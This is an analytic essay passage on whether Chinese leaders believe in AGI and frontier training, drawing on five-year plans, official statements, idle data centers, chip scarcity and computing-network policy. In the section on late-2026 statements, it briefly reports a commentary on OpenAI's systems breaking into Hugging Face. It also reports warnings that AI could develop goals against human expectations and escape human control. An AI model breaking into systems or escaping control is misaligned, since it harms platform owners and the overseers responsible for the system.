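Statements by Chinese leaders are more direct evidence, but they are hard to interpret because the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, also means "general-purpose AI." The term can refer to a machine that matches people at nearly everything, or to a chatbot that can both translate and write code.

In the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo called for the development of 通用人工智能. The Believer takes this as a commitment to AGI. The Skeptic points to an article published a couple of months later in People's Daily, the party's newspaper, that explained what the Politburo meant. The article contrasted general-purpose AI with specialized AI and said the general kind was in its early stages. Party newspapers often clarify what leaders meant, so the article is good evidence that the Politburo had versatile software in mind.

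The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, is similarly ambiguous. In it, officials encourage the "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI." Two contributors to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a forum of China specialists, read this passage differently. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society takes it to mean AGI and counts it among the signs of a more ambitious plan. The writer Johanna Costigan says it is as close as the plan comes to mentioning AGI, and thinks "pathways" points to a longer-term goal. She also notes that the government's work report for 2026 omits AGI. If leaders had expected AGI within a year or two, they would probably have included it in that one-year plan.

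The new plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan. Officials raised AI to the top of their agenda but referred to AGI in a cautious phrase.

### The case that AGI is central

The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organization, disagrees in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. The paper traces the idea of AGI from the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which included research on general AI models and theory, to the AI+ action plan of August 2025. In 2020 the city of Beijing, with support from two central ministries, helped found an institute for general AI to build agents with humanlike cognitive abilities. In 2023 the city issued measures covering shared computing, training data and new routes to AGI, and other local governments followed.

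The institute is solid evidence that parts of the state took AGI seriously before ChatGPT. Much of the other evidence depends on reading terms broadly. Jamestown counts a 2018 speech by Xi Jinping, though it concedes he didn't use the term. It also counts a 2025 MIIT meeting about "general large models," where "general" distinguishes them from models built for one industry. Its examples from Inner Mongolia and Anhui are competitions for AI applications. By this standard, almost any official praise of "new-generation AI" would count as a statement about AGI. That would include a May 2026 article in the party journal Qiushi by Yu Xiaohui, the president of CAICT, who wrote that speeding up the development of new-generation AI was a strategic question for China (准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局).

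Jamestown makes a good case that Beijing's enthusiasm for applications need not reflect doubt. A government can spread AI through factories and hospitals while it pays for research on AGI, and each can help the other. CSET similarly finds that the Chinese state supports several routes to AGI, including large language models, AI modeled on the brain, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world through robots and other machines. Several leading Chinese scientists think the embodied route is the most likely to succeed.

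CSET's findings separate belief in AGI from belief in frontier training. An official who expected AGI to come from robots would see little reason to put 100,000 chips in one hall to train a language model. That official could expect AGI quite soon and still doubt that frontier training would pay off. The scattered chips are at best evidence of that doubt, but ChinaTalk treats the two beliefs as one when it asks whether China is racing to AGI.

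### The case for doubt

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers were unconvinced that AGI was imminent. These advisers saw today's models as a promising step toward AGI, but probably not enough to reach it. This fits CSET's account of a state that supports several routes at once. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also found no sign of a large national AGI project, and thought it unclear whether top leaders even wanted AGI. Their article argues for cooperation between the two countries, which is easier to recommend if China isn't racing. They don't name or count the advisers, so "most" is their own judgment as specialists.

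The AI+ plan is also mainly about using AI. Its target is more than 90 percent adoption of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices, which a country could achieve with models well behind the frontier. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the goal more broadly, as integrating AI across 90 percent of the economy by 2030.

Brookings describes Chinese companies as competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products, and says they talk about AGI less than American companies do. It attributes this to both policy and necessity, since companies that can't buy enough chips have to make the most of what they have. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, a June 2026 essay in a sister journal of Qiushi, the scholar Yang Jianlei calls AI a tool rather than another kind of mind. Yang hopes China can leave behind the Western habit of piling up computing and electricity. But he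 also admits that China still depends on others for high-end training chips, and presents the new path as a response to that pressure. It is unclear whether he thinks brute force is the wrong approach or is making the best of a shortage.

State funding is clearer evidence. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan for AI over five years, or about 28 billion dollars a year, and its chairman named computing centers in the eight hubs as a priority. But according to ChinaTalk, the money was also meant to cover chips, data, robots, small aircraft, new materials and biological manufacturing. The bank and its partners valued AI highly, but they spread the money widely, much as others had spread the chips.

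### What officials said in late 2026

The official tone changed in the second half of 2026, mostly about AI's dangers. On July 17 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai and asked how people should live with machines once the machines begin to think. He called for laws, monitoring and emergency plans to keep AI under human control, according to China News Service's *人工智能向何处去？* (2026). He also encouraged open-source models and wider use of AI in industry. Xinhua's commentary on the speech grouped his proposals under openness, safety, culture and international governance, and none of the proposals made AGI a national goal.

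A week later, Qiushi's website ran a commentary on how OpenAI's own systems broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, Zhong Yan wrote that more and more people consider loss of control a real risk. Zhong repeated Musk's forecast that AI might surpass human intelligence by 2030, but also quoted the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears are overblown.

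According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Qiushi went further in November, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on this kind of risk in such an authoritative publication. But the Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, and the article didn't call for slowing down. It may represent only the journal's view.

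These warnings contradict VandeHei's claim in September that China doesn't worry about rogue AI. They also support a point the Believer made in 2025, that people who fear AGI must think it is possible. An official who warns of an intelligence explosion takes very powerful AI more seriously than the Skeptic's officials did.

But leaders can fear AGI without expecting frontier training to bring profit or power, and that fear could even make them less eager to hurry. Some officials also focus more on a different security worry. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's spy agency, warned that AI could sway public opinion and threaten political security. Today's models can already do that, so his warning isn't evidence that he fears AGI.

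CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said that month that it "attaches importance" to President Trump's decision to call AI "super intelligence." This is even weaker evidence, because the statement was a diplomatic courtesy about a name.

The statements of late 2026 also came too late to explain the building boom. The July commentary was written in response to a recent break-in, and all of these officials and writers had seen three more years of progress than the people who ordered chips in 2023. Chinese leaders could have doubted in 2023 that frontier training would soon pay off and taken it much more seriously by November 2026. The post by jacquesthibs gives the impression that Chinese AI companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Zhipu, for example,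 wants its next model to train itself entirely.

### How much the idle centers add

The direct evidence suggests that in 2023 and 2024 central leaders had only a weak belief that frontier training would soon pay off. They put AI high on their agenda, but they described general-purpose AI as a long-term research subject and spread state money over many technologies. It is less clear that they still held this view in late 2026, although they continued to protect Chinese chipmakers even when that meant slower training.

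The idle local centers are very little evidence of weak belief. Companies that wanted AGI passed them over too, many of their chips were unsuitable, and some of the buildings had no AI chips at all. Heavy underuse was almost as likely under strong belief as under weak belief, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The scattering of good chips is stronger evidence, because central leaders could have pressed state-owned companies to build one or two large clusters in 2024 and did not. But export controls and the lack of experience with Chinese chips made that choice understandable even if leaders strongly believed training would soon pay off, so a ratio of 1.5 in favor of weak belief seems generous.

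Someone who thought, from the speeches and plans, that weak belief was 70 percent likely would move to about 78 percent after considering how scattered the chips are. Even that may be too much, because some of the specialists who describe Chinese leaders as doubtful had already used the missing clusters to reach their view, as ChinaTalk did openly. A reader who accepts ChinaTalk's verdict and then treats the scattered chips as separate evidence is counting them twice.

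## What did Beijing's response to the waste reveal?

Central officials decided how to respond once they knew about the idle data centers, most of which they did not own. Their response is therefore better evidence than the data centers themselves of what they expected from AI, at least for 2024 to 2026.

By April 2024, officials in Beijing had heard a warning of a glut from Shan Zhiguang, a researcher under the NDRC. At about the same time, a vice minister at MIIT promised to put more effort into AI computing, though he also wanted centers to make better use of it. China Securities Journal reported the promise and noted that China had 70 EFLOPS of AI computing at the end of 2023, against a target of 105 for 2025, which left plenty of room to build. MIIT was still working toward that target while Shan feared a surplus, so the central government had no single view that spring.

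### Old rules and new ones

| Date | Who acted | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | NDRC and three other departments | No support for new large centers in areas with less than half of their rack space equipped; new large centers to go in the hub clusters, in principle |
| July 2024 | NDRC, MIIT and two other bodies | The same 50 percent rule for cities; faster energy reviews for AI centers in a national plan |
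| Spring 2025 | NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration | A nationwide count of computing capacity, with closer scrutiny of new projects |
| May 2025 | MIIT | A plan to link public computing across the country by 2028 |
| July 2025 | Xi Jinping | Criticism of provinces for all choosing the same industries |
| October 2025 | NDRC | No new large centers outside the hubs, in principle |
| March 2026 | National People's Congress | A Five-Year Plan with tighter control of sites and an interest in very large clusters |

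The 50 percent rule predates East Data West Computing, although The Strategist presents it as a response to that program's failures. The rule was already in the late-2021 plan for data centers and 5G, which the NDRC announced two months before it launched the program. China Daily's *Green data centers in focus* (2021) gave the purpose as preventing "haphazard development." Officials wrote the rule before ChatGPT and the American controls on AI chips, so it can't show what they thought of either.

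The rule on where to build large centers has a similar history. In 2021 officials wanted new ones in the hub clusters "in principle." In the July 2024 action plan, they only asked builders to prioritize those clusters. By October 2025, Huxiu reports, the NDRC was again ruling out, in principle, large new centers outside the clusters. Officials most likely repeated the rule because local governments had ignored the earlier versions.

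The 2024 plan newly required local governments to speed up energy reviews for AI centers that belonged to a national plan for the industry, and to guarantee those centers green power. The same document therefore restricted building in half-empty cities and sped up projects that the central government had chosen, and it came out before most of the press reports about idle centers. But Xinhua's *China sets green targets for data centers* (2024) treated the whole package as energy policy, and the plan does not specify whether the favored centers would train models or run them.

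### Counting the chips

Citing two people familiar with the matter and a document, Reuters reported in July 2025 that the NDRC was assessing the whole sector. An official text confirms the survey. On April 17, 2025, Shanghai's economy and informatization commission passed on a request for data from the NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration. Companies had five days to report on every computing center they had built, started or planned as of midnight on March 31. The commission asked for figures on investment, rack occupancy rates, the number of chips and the share of them made in China. It also forbade anyone to leak the answers.

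In the spring of 2025, central officials were still asking how many chips there were, so they probably didn't know where all the idle ones were. This complicates the argument that leaders who believed in frontier training would have gathered the idle chips in 2024. But since late 2021, local governments had been required to register every data center with more than 100 standard racks and send Beijing a yearly list of sizes, rack-up rates and energy use. A government in a hurry could easily have added a question about chips and found out sooner.

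According to Reuters, the NDRC also tightened scrutiny of projects planned after March 20, 2025, and barred local governments from taking part in small ones. One person familiar with the matter said that, to pass, a project needed a purchase agreement for its computing power and had to meet a minimum rate of use, but gave no thresholds. Neither condition appears in the Shanghai notice.

If that account is right, it is strong evidence against a deliberate hedge. Reserve capacity has no customer yet, so requiring every project to have one nearly forbids reserves. Suppose officials had a 10 percent chance of imposing such a rule if they wanted a reserve, and a 50 percent chance if they didn't. The rule would then count five to one against a hedge. These numbers are invented, and the account's reliance on one anonymous source weakens the evidence further, but it is hard to think of plausible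 numbers that would favor a hedge.

The rule fits the problem of local speculation much better, although builders could get around it. A project manager told Reuters that investors had expected the government and state-owned companies to buy their computing power. A city could satisfy the NDRC by having one of its own companies sign the agreement. Signed contracts can also fall through, as many of Lotus's did.

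### Xi's question

In mid-July 2025 Xi Jinping complained at a meeting in Beijing that local officials always proposed AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles, and asked, "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" The People's Daily printed the remark on its front page, and Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) linked it to worries about trade disputes and falling domestic prices.

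The meeting was about cities, and Xi's speech, which Qiushi (2026) published six months later, advised them to build on their own strengths and avoid "homogeneous competition." He also acknowledged that they could no longer rely on selling land. Transport Topics' *Xi Warns Officials Against Superficial Economic Gains* reports that he attacked inflated growth figures and "reckless" projects at a conference on the economy in December 2025, and called for officials to answer for them.

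Xi was asking who should build, and he left open how much AI would be worth. His remark also covered electric cars, an industry China leads, and nobody thinks it shows that he doubts them. It is no better as evidence that he doubts AI. A leader who expected AGI in two years would have had just as much reason to stop a county in Shandong from buying chips.

The remark matters more for the explanation based on local officials' careers. A mayor who had built a computing center to impress his superiors now had reason to think it might displease them. Many cities still named AI in their new five-year plans.

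### The money

Reuters also reviewed government procurement documents for computing centers and found a little over 2.4 billion yuan of state investment in 2023, 24.7 billion in 2024 and 12.4 billion in 2025 up to the article's publication in late July. Depending on whether the last figure covers six months or nearly seven, the yearly pace was between 21 and 25 billion yuan, about the same as in 2024. Spending had not collapsed after the March cut-off, though projects planned earlier could presumably go ahead.

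Central officials had been trying to steer large projects into the hubs since 2021, but most of the 2025 state spending that Reuters could see went to Xinjiang, which has no hub.

Cancellations rose from 11 in 2023, or about one a month, to more than 100 in the following 18 months, or at least five and a half a month. Reuters took this as a sign that local governments were worried about their returns. But spending rose even faster. There were 4.6 cancellations per billion yuan of procurement in 2023, while 100 cancellations against the 37.1 billion yuan of 2024 and early 2025 is only 2.7 per billion. Cancellations would have had to reach about 170 to keep up with spending. The comparison is crude because projects differ in size, but it gives little support to the idea that local governments had become much more careful. Most of those 18 months also came before the NDRC's assessment, so the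 assessment can't have caused most of the cancellations.

The count leaves out much of what the state spent, because government procurement documents don't normally cover the telecom companies. According to 缪, those companies issued more than half of the tender announcements for AI centers in the first half of 2024. That April, China Mobile ordered nearly 8,000 AI servers, which China Securities Journal called the industry's largest single order so far. At 2.4 million yuan each, the price of Lotus's better machines, the servers would have cost about 19 billion yuan. Even at half that price, they would have cost four times the state investment that Reuters found for all of 2023.

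Procurement documents also leave out private spending. Huxiu puts the planned investment in 128 AI center projects in the first quarter of 2025 at more than 430 billion yuan, about 35 times what Reuters counted for a longer period. Chinese builders often announce far more than they spend, so the true gap is smaller. Even so, the documents can show how eager some local governments were, but not how much China was investing.

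No comparable count is known for the rest of 2025 or for 2026, so growth in capacity has to serve as a proxy for spending. That growth did not slow. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives the National Data Administration's figure for AI computing at the end of 2025 as 1,590 EFLOPS. The official figure for June 2026 was 2,185, up 37 percent in half a year. From the end of December to March, AI capacity rose 18 percent while the number of racks rose 5 percent, from about 13.7 million to 14.5 million, as one would expect if owners were putting newer chips into buildings they already had.

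The richest cities also kept expanding. The city of Beijing added 22 EFLOPS of AI computing in the first half of 2026 and planned another 50 in the second half, according to *China, long seen as the world's factory* (Deng, 2026). These figures include private companies, and newer chips deliver more computing per yuan, so the totals can't show whether the state's own spending rose or fell. They do show that the limits on small local projects did not extend to computing as a whole.

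### How the national network should work

MIIT responded by releasing a plan on May 30, 2025, to connect existing data center capacity (CGTN, 2025). CAICT and the three telecom companies had begun building a test network two weeks earlier, according to China News Service.

In the interconnection plan, MIIT describes something like a marketplace. The owner of a computing center registers its capacity and receives a code that records the center's owner and location, what type of chips it has and how powerful they are. Regional and industry platforms collect these codes and track which chips are free. When a customer asks for a certain amount of computing, the system finds a suitable center and a network route to it, and the work moves there. The customer pays by the card-hour. Chen Yili, a CAICT engineer, told a conference in June 2025 that users wouldn't need to know which chips were doing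 the work.

A code can show a customer in Shanghai that 500 Huawei chips are available in Gansu, but it can't make software written for Nvidia chips run on them. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* suggests that MIIT may have to let customers choose their hardware, which would help fill the Nvidia centers but might do little for the Huawei ones.

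Sending data to a distant center can also take longer than processing it. A customer with 100 terabytes of data and a 10-gigabit-per-second line would need 22 hours to send it. That delay is acceptable before a month of training but makes no sense for an hour of analysis. The plan lists scheduling work across centers among the problems that engineers still had to solve, so MIIT knew the technology was unfinished.

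By 2026 officials could monitor much more computing capacity than they could send work to. The National Data Administration reported that a national platform was monitoring 1,129 facilities and could send work to 110 EFLOPS of computing. That equals 7 percent of China's AI capacity at the end of 2025, or less if some of the 110 EFLOPS comes from ordinary processors. Huxiu says the platform had connected about 70 percent of AI computing. Both figures can be right if most of the connected centers report their status but do not accept outside work.

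MIIT was meanwhile building its own system. In a 2026 notice, Shanghai officials described the system's national node as finished and invited companies to apply to run nodes for particular industries. Hohhot, the city nearest the Horinger cluster, still needed breakthroughs in utilization and in sending work between regions, according to *从“中国云谷”迈向“世界算谷”* (2026), an article in the statistics bureau's newspaper.

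This slow schedule is mild evidence that officials did not strongly believe frontier training would soon pay off. If they had expected large returns within two years, they would probably not have given themselves until 2028 to make idle chips available. But even officials who expected such returns might have put their effort elsewhere, because they would have known that scattered chips are nearly useless for frontier training. MIIT also gave low utilization as one of its reasons for the network, which is further evidence that officials had not planned the spare capacity as a reserve.

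### "Very large" clusters

The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 combines tighter control with larger projects. In DigiChina's forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China quotes its instruction to "coordinate the layout and orderly construction of computing infrastructure." She interprets this as the central government taking back the decision about where to build. Paul Triolo lists what the plan promotes, including national hub clusters, government purchases of computing services, and support for companies that rent out computing power.

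The plan appeared in the same month that Alibaba Cloud raised its AI computing prices by up to 34 percent, according to an industry newsletter. So officials were holding back small local centers during a shortage, presumably because they no longer thought building more of them would relieve it.

The Five-Year Plan commits Beijing only to assessing the case for very large clusters, but the government's work report, published the same month, lists them among the infrastructure projects to carry out, according to Xiao Yao's summary in *时代的选择* (2026). This weakens the argument that Beijing had made no commitment to the kind of computing that frontier training requires, although the listing does not itself allocate funding.

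The commitment also depends on what "very large" means. In June 2026 Chongqing's city government used the phrase for clusters of about 10,000 chips, which it wanted companies to build at a base in Xinjiang. If the chips were like those in China Mobile's Harbin center, 10,000 of them would take about ten years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. Newer chips would shorten that, but not to a few months. China had 42 clusters of at least 10,000 chips by the end of 2025, according to Xiao, so an official could call a cluster very large without having frontier training in mind. The projects in Qingyang and Jinan, designed for 100,000 chips, would be stronger evidence of an interest in frontier training if they found tenants.

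Chongqing's plan also shows how poorly the restraint worked. Eight months after the NDRC repeated that large centers belonged in the hubs, Chongqing, a hub city, was planning big clusters in a region with no hub. It wanted to be able to dispatch 100 EFLOPS of computing by 2027, almost as much as the national platform could dispatch at the end of 2025.

### Scarce chips as an explanation

Beijing limited small projects and supported large ones, as one would expect from a government cleaning up after local speculation. Officials who believed strongly in frontier training would want very large clusters, and would limit small centers because they were using up chips that the large ones needed. Officials with little belief in it would be just as likely to impose the limits, but would have less reason to want the clusters.

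A chip shortage could explain the whole pattern, whatever Beijing believes about AGI. Raising average use from 30 to 60 percent would do as much for customers as doubling the number of chips, without requiring new factories. Schaefer makes this case, arguing that the government can do little more to speed up the engineering of advanced chips but can cut waste directly. A government interested only in AI for hospitals, banks and chatbots would have the same reason to keep chips out of half-empty county data centers.

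Her strongest example is the plan's support for public clouds. CAICT puts Chinese organizations' "cloud utilization rate" at about 28 percent, compared with 60 percent in the United States. The rate seems to measure how much organizations rely on clouds rather than how busy the chips are. Organizations that keep their own servers compete for the same limited supply of AI chips and manage them less well than Alibaba or Huawei would. Moving these organizations onto public clouds would save chips and put more computing in the hands of companies that train leading models, so even a policy meant only to improve efficiency could help frontier training.

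Scarcity doesn't fully explain Beijing's response. Officials wrote the 50 percent rule before the chip controls existed, and a government that only wanted more computing power would not have limited imports of Nvidia's H200. Beijing limited those imports to protect Chinese chipmakers, but that goal doesn't depend on a view about AGI either.

How officials use the concentrated chips would be a better test, because scarcity gives them a reason to concentrate chips but not to prefer one use over another. An order giving a frontier developer first claim on a new cluster would be strong evidence of belief in frontier training, but no such order is known. In 2026 local officials mostly talked about selling tokens, which involves inference. The city of Beijing was promoting a "token economy," Chongqing wanted "token factories" in Xinjiang, and Hohhot had opened a token trading zone and was still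 looking for business for it.

The clearest exception is in MIIT's interconnection plan, where the ministry calls for software that would let 10,000 or even 100,000 chips of different makes train a single model with up to ten trillion parameters. So in May 2025 someone at the ministry was thinking about training on a very large scale with the mixed chips China already had. The plan sets no deadline or budget for that goal.
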